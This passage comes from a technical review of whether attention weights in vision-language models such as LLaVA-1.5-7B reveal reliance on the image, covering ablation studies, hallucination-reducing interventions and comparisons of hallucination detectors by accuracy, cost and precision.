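*VisiPruner* provides some evidence about longer answers. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the image and prompt as usual, then removed the image tokens from its memory while it generated the answer. On MM-Vet, a test with longer answers, its score for recognising what is in the image fell only from 36.1 to 33.1, but its score for reading text in images fell from 23.9 to 13.5. The prompt tokens had apparently stored enough visual information for much of the recognition, but less of the fine detail.

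This also makes PAS harder to interpret. A model that attends to its earlier text may be predicting from the textual context, but it may also be retrieving visual information that the text tokens have picked up from the image.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued about what attention weights reveal well before today's vision-language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the results using a single set of attention weights. They argued that if the weights give a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model made its prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

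The weights did poorly on both tests. On film reviews, their rank correlation was 0.37 with a gradient-based measure of importance and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient-based measure rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight on one position does not correspond to a single word.

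For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often succeeded. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random often had little effect. An exception was recognising diabetes from medical records. For patients with diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

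Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. With 179 words in an average film review and only two possible answers, many sets of weights will lead to the same prediction.

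"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes first checking whether a task needs attention at all. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score only from 96.4% to 96.0%, so changing the weights there could reveal little. The score fell further on a diabetes task, from 77.5% to 70.6%.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the learned weights were useful outside the original model by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 score of 40.4% with equal weights, 69.9% with weights it learned itself and 75.3% with the recurrent network's weights. They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. With weights from such a model, the simpler network scored only 50.3% on the diabetes task, but on another medical task these weights worked as well as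 the originals.

The two papers set different standards for a faithful explanation. For Jain and Wallace, attention weights are a faithful explanation only if very different weights would not lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter allow several explanations, and count an alternative as evidence against faithfulness only if a trained model could consistently produce it. Neither standard measures causal reliance on an image, although leaving out one word at a time comes close.

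### Which arguments apply to vision-language models

Jain and Wallace's point about mixed information applies strongly to transformers. After the first layer, a text token's vector can contain information from any earlier token, including image tokens. Image tokens already contain mixed information when they reach the language model, because CLIP exchanges information between patches. A weight on a patch is therefore a weight on the vector at that position, which may contain information from outside the patch.

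The finding that different attention weights can give the same prediction holds in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B but not in its middle layers. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on this model, moving all the attention that text tokens gave the image onto a single image token. In the first two layers, this left accuracy on the question set GQA at 62.0%, and the choice of token made little difference. In the middle layers, accuracy fell to 49.4%.

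Total attention to the image in layer 0 alone detects LLaVA's hallucinations well, even though almost any image token at that depth can substitute for all the others. The model seems to take hardly any visual content from the image in that layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors measure how closely the model looks at the picture.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. Concentrating all attention on one patch creates a pattern the model would probably never produce, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the unfamiliar pattern. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret, because it shows the model didn't need the original attention distribution for that task.

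Their test with the simpler network is closer to what a hallucination detector does, because it checks whether attention weights are useful to another classifier, not whether they explain the original model's decision.

Attention weights are harder to interpret in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads that each produce a set of weights for every token, than in the 2019 models, which had one set per prediction. If several heads carry the same information, changing one may have no effect even though the model normally uses that head. A head can also have a large effect with little attention to the image, if the value vectors it reads are long or the text tokens it attends to already contain visual information.

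## Experiments that compare attention with the effect of removing heads or image tokens

An ablation removes a head or an image token and records how the output changes, so it measures causal reliance directly. Several groups have used ablations to check how well attention weights can stand in for reliance. Their results bear on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does attention predict hallucination?
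- Does attention track causal reliance?
- Does causal reliance predict truth?

A warning system can work as long as attention to the image predicts hallucination. But if a developer wants to explain a warning by saying that the image had little influence on the word, attention must also track how much the model relied on the image, and that reliance must predict whether the word is correct.

Evidence on two of these links doesn't settle the remaining one. If *r<sub>AR</sub>* is the correlation between attention and reliance, and *r<sub>RT</sub>* is the correlation between reliance and truth, then the correlation between attention and truth can be as low as

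$$r_{AR}\, r_{RT} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AR}^2)(1 - r_{RT}^2)}$$

With both correlations at 0.70, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. Attention could therefore correlate fairly well with reliance, and reliance with truth, while attention was useless for detecting hallucinations. Attention can also detect hallucinations through a word's position in the caption without correlating with reliance at all.

### Removing many heads at once

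*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of attention with ablation. It covers ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The experiments used 200 COCO images that had a single main object and that the model had answered correctly.

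To ablate a head, they replaced the keys and values of its image tokens with averages from 100 other COCO images. The head still attends to image tokens, but their keys and values no longer contain information about the particular picture. Setting the keys and values to zero would be simpler, but would give the model an input unlike anything it normally processes.

Removing one head at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B usually had little effect. The researchers scaled the model's score for the correct word so that it was 1 with every head intact and 0 with every head removed. In 80% of cases, removing any single head lowered the score by no more than 0.05. The heads may still matter, because other heads can supply the same information when one is missing.

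Kim and colleagues therefore ablated a random 75% of the heads and recorded the score, and did this 10,000 times for every image. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{k} \theta_k x_k$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if head *k* is intact and 0 if it is ablated. A coefficient *θ<sub>k</sub>* of 0.10 means leaving the head intact raises the predicted score by 0.10, a tenth of the total effect of the picture. The researchers call this method head attribution. On combinations of heads that were not used to fit it, the linear model explained 77% to 92% of the variation in the score, depending on the vision-language model.

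To check the coefficients, they ablated every head and then restored heads in order of their coefficients until the score reached 0.8. They also started with every head intact and removed heads in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. Both tests took fewer heads with this order than with a random order or one based on image attention or the effect of removing each head alone. Pushing the score below 0.2 took many more heads than raising it to 0.8, particularly in larger models, which again suggests redundancy.

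*Process then Retrieve* (2026) found a similar result for captions. It removed the heads that contributed most to vision and had another model judge the captions. The share of accurate captions fell from 83% with all heads intact to 81% without the top 5, 78% without the top 10, and 66% without the top 20.

A coefficient from head attribution measures what a head contributes when three-quarters of the other heads are missing and so can't compensate for it, which isn't quite the same as the head's importance in normal use. The results were stable once the researchers ablated more than half of the heads, but an intact model may use its heads differently. The method also takes about 0.8 GPU hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is far too slow for detection.

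### A head's attention and its contribution

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its coefficient. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. The researchers conclude that image attention is not a reliable sign of a head's importance.

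This is a problem for SVAR, which gives every head in its range of layers the same weight. But the comparison is between different heads, whereas a detector compares the same heads at different words. Suppose head A always gives the image 0.60 of its attention and contributes almost nothing, while head B gives it 0.05 and contributes a lot. Across these two heads, more attention goes with a smaller contribution, but if head B's attention rises to 0.10 for another word, its contribution to that word may double. A classifier with a separate input for each head could use that change and ignore head A.

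Kim and colleagues' measure of attention may also have hidden a relationship between a head's attention to the image and its importance. They averaged each head's image attention over all of the roughly 20 text tokens in the prompt, although their results show that most of these tokens play no part in carrying image information. When they blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time, it mattered much only within the marker that opens the model's turn, which includes the final token, from which the model predicts its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B splits this marker into five tokens, and the score stayed at 97.7% of its previous level when image information reached just three of them. A head that attends to the image only from those tokens would have a low average despite being important.

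This result may also explain why Salazar and colleagues could block all attention from the last position to the image without losing much accuracy. Other tokens in the marker had received image information and could pass it on.

Which heads mattered depended on the object. The coefficients were similar across photographs of the same kind of object, even when its size and position varied, and across sketches and clip art. Rewording the question changed them little. If attention weights follow a similar pattern, a per-head classifier could partly recognise which object the model is naming and learn which objects the model often hallucinates.

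Kim and colleagues kept only correct answers, so their experiment can't show whether heads contribute less visual information to hallucinated words. It also used one-word answers, with no earlier caption that could suggest an object.

### Which image tokens affect the answer

For the LLaVA models, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with image tokens instead of heads, ablating 75% of the tokens at a time. Attention matched the ablation results more closely for tokens than for heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's attention and its coefficient was 0.70.

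However, this attention map already used information from the ablations. In simplified notation, the attention to image token *i* was

$$w_i = \sum_{k} \theta_k \sum_{t} \Delta_t \, a^{(k)}_{t,i}$$

where *a* is the weight that head *k* gives to image token *i* from text token *t*, *θ<sub>k</sub>* is the head's coefficient, and *Δ<sub>t</sub>* is the effect of blocking image information at that text token. The sum includes only the heads and text tokens that the earlier ablations had identified as important. The 0.70 therefore shows that attention can locate influential image tokens once ablations have shown which heads to use. It doesn't show that a plain average over heads, as in many detectors, would do as well.

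Even with this help, many tokens with high attention had little effect on the answer. Some were probably attention sinks. Others may have carried information about the image that wasn't needed to name the object. Most of the influential tokens lay on the object but covered only a small part of it, and a few lay in the background.

Influence from outside the object also appears in the image encoder, before the language model runs. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) studied this with causal tracing. They corrupted an image with noise, restored the original vector of one token in one layer, and measured what share of the original output returned, using the same calculation as Salazar and colleagues. For CLIP, the output is a score for how well the image matches a text. Over 100 examples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object mentioned in the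 text was only 0.062. In the encoders of six larger models, every correlation was also below 0.1, with either noise or blur.

The measure of overlap makes these figures hard to interpret. Kumar S and colleagues divide the area that a patch shares with the object's bounding box by the total area that the two cover. A patch that lies inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. They cite a highly influential token with an overlap of 0.049 as evidence that influence and location differ, but its patch could be entirely inside the box. Their other examples, which have no overlap, are more convincing.

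The experiment adds to the evidence that image tokens outside an object can influence what the model says about it, though it didn't measure attention weights or test hallucinated words. A detector that expects attention for a real object's word to fall on that object could flag a correct mention that depends on information stored elsewhere.

### Heads that support hallucinated words

Correct answers can't reveal which heads contribute to hallucination. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, looked for such heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B by removing one head at a time and measuring the change in each word's probability. If *Δ<sub>h</sub>(t)* is the drop in the probability of token *t* without head *h*, the head's score is

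$$S_h = \underset{\text{hallucinated}}{\text{mean}} \, \Delta_h(t) \;-\; \underset{\text{other}}{\text{mean}} \, \Delta_h(t)$$

For example, if removing a head lowers the probability of hallucinated words by 4 percentage points and that of other words by 1 point, its score is 0.03. The researchers divide this score by a measure of how much the effect varies from word to word, so that heads with consistent effects rank higher.

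They then compared the 20 heads at the top of the ranking with the 20 at the bottom. The top heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head and 1.5 times for the bottom heads. The top heads' attention patterns were also closer to those of Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA was built, with a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.69 for the bottom heads. Sun and colleagues suggest that the top heads kept more of their behaviour from the text-only model.

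This experiment links attention to hallucination through an ablation, which the detection studies don't do. But the ratio sums attention over every position in the sequence, so it describes a head's general tendency rather than its behavior at a hallucinated word. The comparison group also includes all tokens that aren't hallucinated. If many of these are words such as "the" and "with," a head that helps the model name objects in general could look as if it specifically supports hallucinations.

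The bottom group is ambiguous too. Sun and colleagues describe its heads as having little effect on hallucinated words, but the score is a difference between two averages, so the lowest scores could belong to heads that matter a great deal for other words. They also removed only one head at a time, so they may have missed important heads whose removal other heads can compensate for.

After the ablations, they adjusted any of the top 20 heads whose attention to text exceeded a set limit, multiplying its attention to text by 0.1 and its attention to the image by 3.5. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 51.8% to 32.1%, and the model's score on the MM-Vet test rose from 27.6 to 30.5. These heads clearly affect hallucination, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reduction came from more attention to the image or less attention to text.

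Attention can also help researchers choose which heads to ablate. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much their image attention dropped around hallucinated words. They still needed to remove the candidate heads to confirm which ones affected the probability of those words, and they kept 32. Intervening on these heads with a small trained add-on and a controller that runs during generation lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 37.0% to 23.0%.

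### Learning which heads to trust

The best case for attention as a measure of reliance comes from text-only language models. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a method called AT2 to predict what would happen if someone removed part of the input. It gives each part *s* of the input a score:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A^{(\ell,h)}(s)$$

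*A* is the attention that a head gives to *s*, averaged over the output tokens, and *θ* is a learned coefficient for that head. Suppose head 1 has a coefficient of 0.50 and head 2 has a coefficient of 0.05. One sentence receives 0.30 of head 1's attention and 0.20 of head 2's, while another receives 0.05 and 0.70. The second sentence gets more attention on average, but the first has a higher score (0.16 compared with 0.06).

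To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding a random half of the input tokens each time, for a total of 64,000 runs. They then tested AT2 on new examples. In one test, they removed the five parts with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. In the other, they removed random parts and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones.

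AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the ablations for every new example, which takes at least 32 runs per example. It clearly beat plain averaging over heads, which did particularly badly on the model Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as a single run of the model.

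So attention weights can contain enough information to predict reliance, even when their average doesn't. Kim and colleagues could likewise locate the influential image tokens from attention after using ablations to decide how much weight to give each head. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only text models. Reliance may be harder to predict for images, because neighbouring patches often carry similar information and removing one may change little.

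AT2 and Lookback Lens use almost the same inputs, but Lookback Lens learns from labels that mark text as correct or incorrect, while AT2 learns from the effects of ablation. A head could be useful for one and useless for the other. Training a detector on CHAIR labels therefore doesn't make it a measure of reliance, even if its AUROC is high.

AT2 can also give a high score to a source that led to a false statement, because it measures influence, not correctness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish a source that influenced a statement from one that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, AT2 should give that sentence a high score.

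### What raising attention to the image shows

The intervention by Jiang and colleagues is often the strongest reason for thinking that too little attention to the image causes hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it roughly halved the share of captions with a hallucination. It works on the match scores that a head computes before softmax. For each image token *i* in layers 5 to 18, the new score is

$$s'^{(h)}_i = s^{(h)}_i + \alpha \, \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} \left| s^{(h')}_i \right|$$

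with *α* = 0.5 for this model. If the average size of the scores for every image token is 2, each score rises by 1, which multiplies the token's weight by 2.7 before softmax rescales the total. A head that gave the image 12% of its attention would then give it 27%.

The formula also changes where the attention goes, because image tokens with large scores in many heads get the largest increase. Jiang and colleagues compared it with part of an earlier method, PAI, which increases each head's scores using only that head. Both methods acted on the same layers. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucination:

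| Model | No change | Each head separately | Average over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6% | 45.8% | 23.8% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8% | 30.2% | 21.4% |

Sharing information between heads adds little on LLaVA, where the two methods work almost equally well, but most of the improvement on Shikra and MiniGPT-4 depends on it. For these two models, the result is therefore weak evidence that the amount of attention alone matters.

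Leaving objects out doesn't fully explain the improvement in the captions, because an F1 score that also penalises missing objects barely changed on LLaVA, falling from 76.7% to 76.1%. The improvement was smaller for short captions, limited to 64 tokens, where the share with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 18.2%. This would be expected if the intervention partly offsets the loss of attention to the image as a caption grows.

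The experiment shows that attention to the image in these layers affects what LLaVA writes, and that increasing it prevents many hallucinations. It doesn't show that low attention caused those hallucinations, because extra visual input could outweigh a misleading suggestion from the text even if the original attention was normal. *AdaIAT* proposes raising attention to the generated text instead, which would make little sense if hallucinations came simply from too much attention to text and too little to the image.

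The experiment also doesn't show that attention weights reveal how much the model relies on the image. It raises attention for every word, real or hallucinated, by much more than the natural difference of about three percentage points between real and hallucinated words. A natural difference that small could come from position or attention sinks and have no effect on the output. In layers 19 to 26, the weights are useful for detecting hallucinations, but raising them doesn't prevent any.

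### When the image causes the false word

Increasing attention to the image should help when a hallucination comes from the text, but experiments by Che and colleagues in *EAZY* show that some hallucinations come from the image.

The picture of a fruit stand in which LLaVA reported apples and oranges shows how this can happen. When the researchers removed the 14 image tokens that these words attended to most, the new caption left out the apples and oranges and mentioned kiwis, which were in the picture. Removing only three of the 14 had the same effect, so the false words depended on the image. All three tokens came from a part of the picture that showed papaya, which the model had apparently misread as apples and oranges.

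On the 200 images selected for causing hallucinations, replacing the five most attended tokens for each hallucinated object with zeros eliminated 74% of the objects, and the share of images with a hallucination fell from 100% to 32%. Replacing the same tokens with the average image token, a random one or a neighbouring one still eliminated between 61% and 67% of the objects.

The error also seems to come from the picture itself rather than from how the model converts it to tokens. On 500 random COCO images, the full method lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 49.6% to 38.8%. Removing the same patches from the original photograph gave 39.0%, and removing them after the image encoder gave 40.4%.

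An earlier version of the paper, *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), reports that the method removed an average of about 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens (1.6%), 5 of Shikra's 256, and 41 of LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880.

The effect was much smaller on random images than on the selected ones, where nearly 70% of captions became free of hallucinations. The selected images may contain more misleading patches, and on random images the method has to find the hallucinated objects by itself, which could explain the gap. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of the share of hallucinations that come from the image in ordinary use.

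Attention is useful for locating the cause of a hallucination. Che and colleagues found that, for real objects, more than 55% of LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image falls inside the object's bounding box in layers 10 to 25. For hallucinated objects, the attention tends to concentrate on something related. For example, when the model mentions a baseball glove that isn't in the image, its attention can fall on a baseball. A detector that checks only for low attention to the image would miss this kind of error.

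### Does reliance on the image predict truth?

A word can depend on the image or not, and in either case it can be real or hallucinated:

| | Real | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **The word depends on the image** | The model recognises a bench and writes "bench" | The model misreads a papaya and writes "apples" |
| **The word depends on the text** | "Fork" follows "plate and knife," and there is a fork | "Fork" follows "plate and knife," and there is no fork |

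Reliance on the image predicts whether a mention is true only if most mentions fall in the top left and bottom right. Image-swapping scores flag a word if it remains likely with other images, and their success suggests that most mentions often do fall there.

Che and colleagues use almost the opposite rule. They treat a word as hallucinated if it disappears from the caption when its most attended image tokens are removed. On their selected images, this rule had an AUROC of 78%, compared with 72% for Internal Confidence.

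Both rules can work because they remove different amounts of the image. A real bench usually covers many patches, so the word "bench" should stay likely when a few patches are removed but become less likely when the whole image is removed. A word that comes from a misread patch may depend on that patch alone, while a word that comes from the text can stay likely after either change. The number of patches that support a word may therefore be a better indicator of whether the object is really there than whether the word depends on the image.

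Restricting attention to influential heads doesn't necessarily make it a good guide to whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues used only the heads that contributed most directly to the model's answer, and their attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same 8% maximum for the same three models, so it probably isn't independent evidence. It also reports that a classifier with 11 attention features was right only 52% to 55% of the time. Neither result rules out better performance on captions, where the same measures can behave differently.

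Models that rely more on particular visual cues do seem to hallucinate more, so the kind of visual evidence a model uses matters as well as the amount. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) edited images to measure how strongly 18 vision-language models relied on such cues, then compared this reliance with how often the models hallucinated on unedited images. The correlation was 0.75, or 0.89 after correcting for each model's bias towards certain answers. The relationship was weaker for individual objects, and the paper claims it only for averages over objects. The measure could help a developer choose between models, but it would be less useful for finding a false word in a caption.

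## Comparison with other detectors, and limits in use

Instead of attention weights, some detectors use a vision-language model's output probabilities or its hidden vectors, which represent each token as it passes through the network. Some of these detectors do about as well as SVAR and PAS.

### How the alternatives work

The simplest alternatives use only the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. If *p(w)* is the probability of word *w* just before the model writes object *o*, the two usual scores are

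$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(o), \qquad \text{Entropy} = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w)$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability of the word the model wrote, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the candidates. Suppose "bench" has a probability of 50%. NLL is the same whether the other 50% goes to one word or is split evenly among a thousand, but entropy is six times as high in the second case. Neither score separates uncertainty about the image from uncertainty about wording. If the model divides its probability between "sofa" and "couch," both scores rise even though the object is in the image.

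*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces Internal Confidence, which applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer and keeps the highest probability that the object's name receives. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this score is the maximum of 18,432 probabilities, so one misleading patch can make a hallucinated object look real.

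Contextual Lens instead scores an object by the highest cosine similarity between the object word's vector and any image token's vector. The original method scored whole sentences, and *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) adapted it to single objects.

Their own detector, GLSim, combines two similarities:

$$\text{GLSim}(o) = w \cos(h_{\text{prompt}}, h_o) + (1-w)\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} \cos(h_i, h_o)$$

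The global part compares the object's vector *h<sub>o</sub>* with the vector of the last prompt token, which tends to summarise the scene. The local part uses the logit lens to find the *K* patches most likely to show the object, then averages their similarity to it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *K* is 32 and *w* is 0.6. In one example, the model mentioned a dining table at a birthday party that had none. The global score was high because tables suit such a scene, but the local score was low because no patch matched. In another, a leather motorcycle seat led to a high local score for a handbag that wasn't there, but the global score was low. On COCO, the two parts have AUROCs of 79.3% and 78.8% separately and 83.7% together.

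Park and Li also tried choosing the patches by attention weight. The local part's AUROC then fell to 66.3%, which fits the evidence that attention sinks draw weight away from the object.

In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to the prompt tokens, because those tokens have already gathered information from the image. They score each object by the highest probability of its name at any prompt token, which had an AUROC of 80.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model computes the prompt tokens before it writes the caption, so the word's position can't directly affect this score. The score could still reflect how often the model hallucinates particular objects. Multiplying SVAR by this score raised SVAR's AUROC from 74.0% to 81.4%. The full detector, InsLen, which adds similarity measures, reached 86.9%.

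Classifiers trained on hidden states can be very accurate, but they need labelled examples for each model. Chuang et al. and Mann et al. compared such classifiers with attention. One layer seems to be enough, because combining layers gave no significant improvement over layer 28 in the text-only experiments for Lookback Lens.

### Memory and time

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured how much memory several detectors need with LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Lai and colleagues measured how much time some of them add. Generating the answer itself took 1,870 milliseconds.

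| Detector | What it uses | Memory | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Output probabilities | 16 GB | – |
| PAS | Attention weights | 18 GB | – |
| SVAR | Attention weights | 18 GB | 13 ms |
| GLSim | Hidden vectors | 19 GB | 95 ms |
| InsLen | Hidden vectors | – | 105 ms |
| Internal Confidence | Hidden vectors from all layers | 30 GB | – |
| EAZY | Attention weights and a new caption | – | 3,897 ms |

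Entropy needs almost no memory beyond the model itself. Attention scores add about 2 GB and GLSim about 3 GB. Internal Confidence adds 14 GB, probably because it computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every image token and layer. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, that is about 590 million probabilities. Processing one layer at a time would take less memory.

SVAR adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate a caption, and GLSim adds about 5%, so speed is unlikely to decide which of the two a developer chooses. EAZY, which removes image tokens and generates the caption again, triples the total time.

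A developer can also ask the model about each object after it finishes the caption. Park and Li found that this took 8.1 seconds per image in total, compared with 1.6 seconds for captioning with GLSim, and was slightly less accurate (79.5% compared with 81.8%). Both accuracies are close to the 78% that a detector would get by accepting every mention.

### Why published scores disagree

Four groups have tested many of the same detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B, each with 5,000 COCO images, labels from word matching and captions of up to 512 tokens. Their AUROC figures, in percent, differ widely:

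| Detector | Park and Li | Lai and colleagues | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 63.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 72.4 |
| Entropy | 64.0 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Internal Confidence | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4 | 70.8 | – | 79.3 |
| SVAR | 74.7 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| GLSim | 83.7 | 83.2 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| PAS | – | – | 84.2 | 84.0 |

The reported results differ most for GLSim. Two other groups came within half a point of the original result, but Hoang-Xuan and colleagues got 64.1%. They cite an earlier workshop version of GLSim and used a slightly different prompt. Neither difference would obviously lower the result by 19 points, though a small change in the implementation could. When Park and Li took the global vector from the last image token instead of the last prompt token, the AUROC of the global part fell from 79.3% to 65.9%.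 A similar mismatch might explain the low figure, but this is a guess.

SVAR's results form two clusters, at 74% to 75% and at about 81%. Counting only first mentions can't fully explain the gap, because Park and Li do so and still get 74.7%. The groups may also have read the attention weights from different positions.

These differences change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. GLSim leads SVAR by nine points in Park and Li's test and by about two in Chen and colleagues'. GLSim, PAS and InsLen each have the best average in the paper that introduced them. Chen and colleagues had no detector of their own, and in their comparison across six models, the averages for SVAR, PAS and GLSim were within two points of one another. InsLen's high scores come from a comparison that left out PAS and word position, so it isn't clear how much it improves on either.

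A detector's rank can also change with the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, GLSim scored 73.3% in one study and 64.7% in another, below SVAR in both.

Precision-recall figures are even harder to compare, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. GLSim's average precision is 94.2% for real objects in Park and Li's paper and 60.7% for hallucinations in Chen and colleagues' paper, although its AUROC is almost the same in both.

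The problem is worse when errors are rare. Lai and colleagues tested SVAR on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated shapes, with correct answers as the positive class. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, which apparently answered nearly all of them correctly, SVAR had an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.5% but an AUROC of 51.2%, barely better than guessing.

### How many warnings are correct

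Neither metric directly shows what a user would see. Suppose captions contain 1,000 object mentions, 20% of them hallucinated, and a detector catches 70% of the hallucinations but wrongly flags 20% of the real objects. The detector would flag 300 mentions, and 160 of those would be real objects.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Real | 160 | 640 | 800 |
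| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 300 warnings, or 47%, are correct. The detection and false-alarm rates behind this result aren't unusually bad. If the scores of real and hallucinated mentions follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 83%, roughly what PAS and GLSim achieve on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on what is done with the flagged words. A person who checks the 300 flagged mentions, 30% of the total, finds 70% of the hallucinations. A program that deletes every flagged word lowers the share of hallucinated mentions from 20% to 8.6%, but it removes more mentions of real objects than of hallucinated ones. In Park and Li's data, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions name about four different objects each, so a user would see roughly one warning per caption.

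In general, if a share *π* of mentions is hallucinated, and the detector catches a share *r* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of real objects, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For 80% of the warnings to be correct in this example, *f* would have to fall from 20% to about 4% without any loss in *r*.

A stricter threshold for flagging objects usually lowers both the share of real objects wrongly flagged and the share of hallucinations caught. For GLSim's accuracy figures, Park and Li chose the threshold that maximises an F1 score for real objects, which favours accepting nearly every object as real. At that threshold, GLSim wrongly flags only 3.4% of real objects, and 72% of its warnings are correct, but those figures imply that it catches only about three in ten hallucinations.

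Warnings also become less reliable as models improve. Lai and colleagues report that 22% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's object mentions are hallucinated, compared with 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7% for LLaVA-RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA trained further on AI feedback. The example detector's warnings would be correct 30% of the time at a hallucination rate of 11%, and 21% of the time at a rate of 7%.

The hallucinations that remain after extra training may also be harder to detect. GLSim's AUROC fell from 83.2% on the original model to 72.4% on LLaVA-RLAIF-V. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra training had already removed the easy cases.

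### Ranking whole answers by their use of the image

Attention can also help choose between several answers, which doesn't require deciding whether any particular word is false. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LookBack*, have a model generate up to 25 answers to the same request and select the one with the highest score. Despite its name, the method doesn't use the lookback ratio. Its attention measure, *A<sub>t</sub>*, is VAR averaged over every head and layer for token *t*. With *p<sub>t</sub>* as the token's probability, the score of an answer is

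$$S = \sum_{t} q_t \left( \log p_t + \alpha \log A_t \right), \qquad q_t = \frac{A_t^{\lambda}}{\sum_j A_j^{\lambda}}$$

The weights *q<sub>t</sub>* give more influence to tokens that attend strongly to the image, such as object names, and less to words like "the." The constant *α* sets how much attention counts relative to probability. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *α* is 7, so doubling a token's attention raises its term as much as multiplying its probability by 128. For InternVL3-8B, *α* is 0.25, so doubling the attention has the same effect as multiplying the probability by only 1.2.

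Output probabilities alone can be a poor guide to whether an answer fits the image. Cho and colleagues tested Self-Certainty, a score based on how concentrated those probabilities are, by using it to select one of 25 answers. When they removed the image, the score still selected the same answer in 36% to 64% of cases, compared with 4% by chance.

Averaged over four benchmarks, LookBack scored 63.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 60.2% for choosing at random and 62.4% for Self-Certainty. It also had the best average on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, by 1.7 and 0.7 points. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading context, it did no better than random choice for InternVL3-8B with 25 candidates. When LookBack and Self-Certainty chose different captions, people preferred LookBack's choice in 50% of judgements and Self-Certainty's in 35%.

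Because attention to the image tends to fall as a caption grows, LookBack might just favour short answers, which have less room for errors. In a control, Cho and colleagues kept LLaVA's 25 candidate answers but scored them with a random photograph in place of the right one, and at least 90% of LookBack's gain over random choice disappeared. A preference for short answers should have remained after the swap, so length probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the swap changes the token probabilities as well as the attention, so the control doesn't show how much attention contributes by itself.

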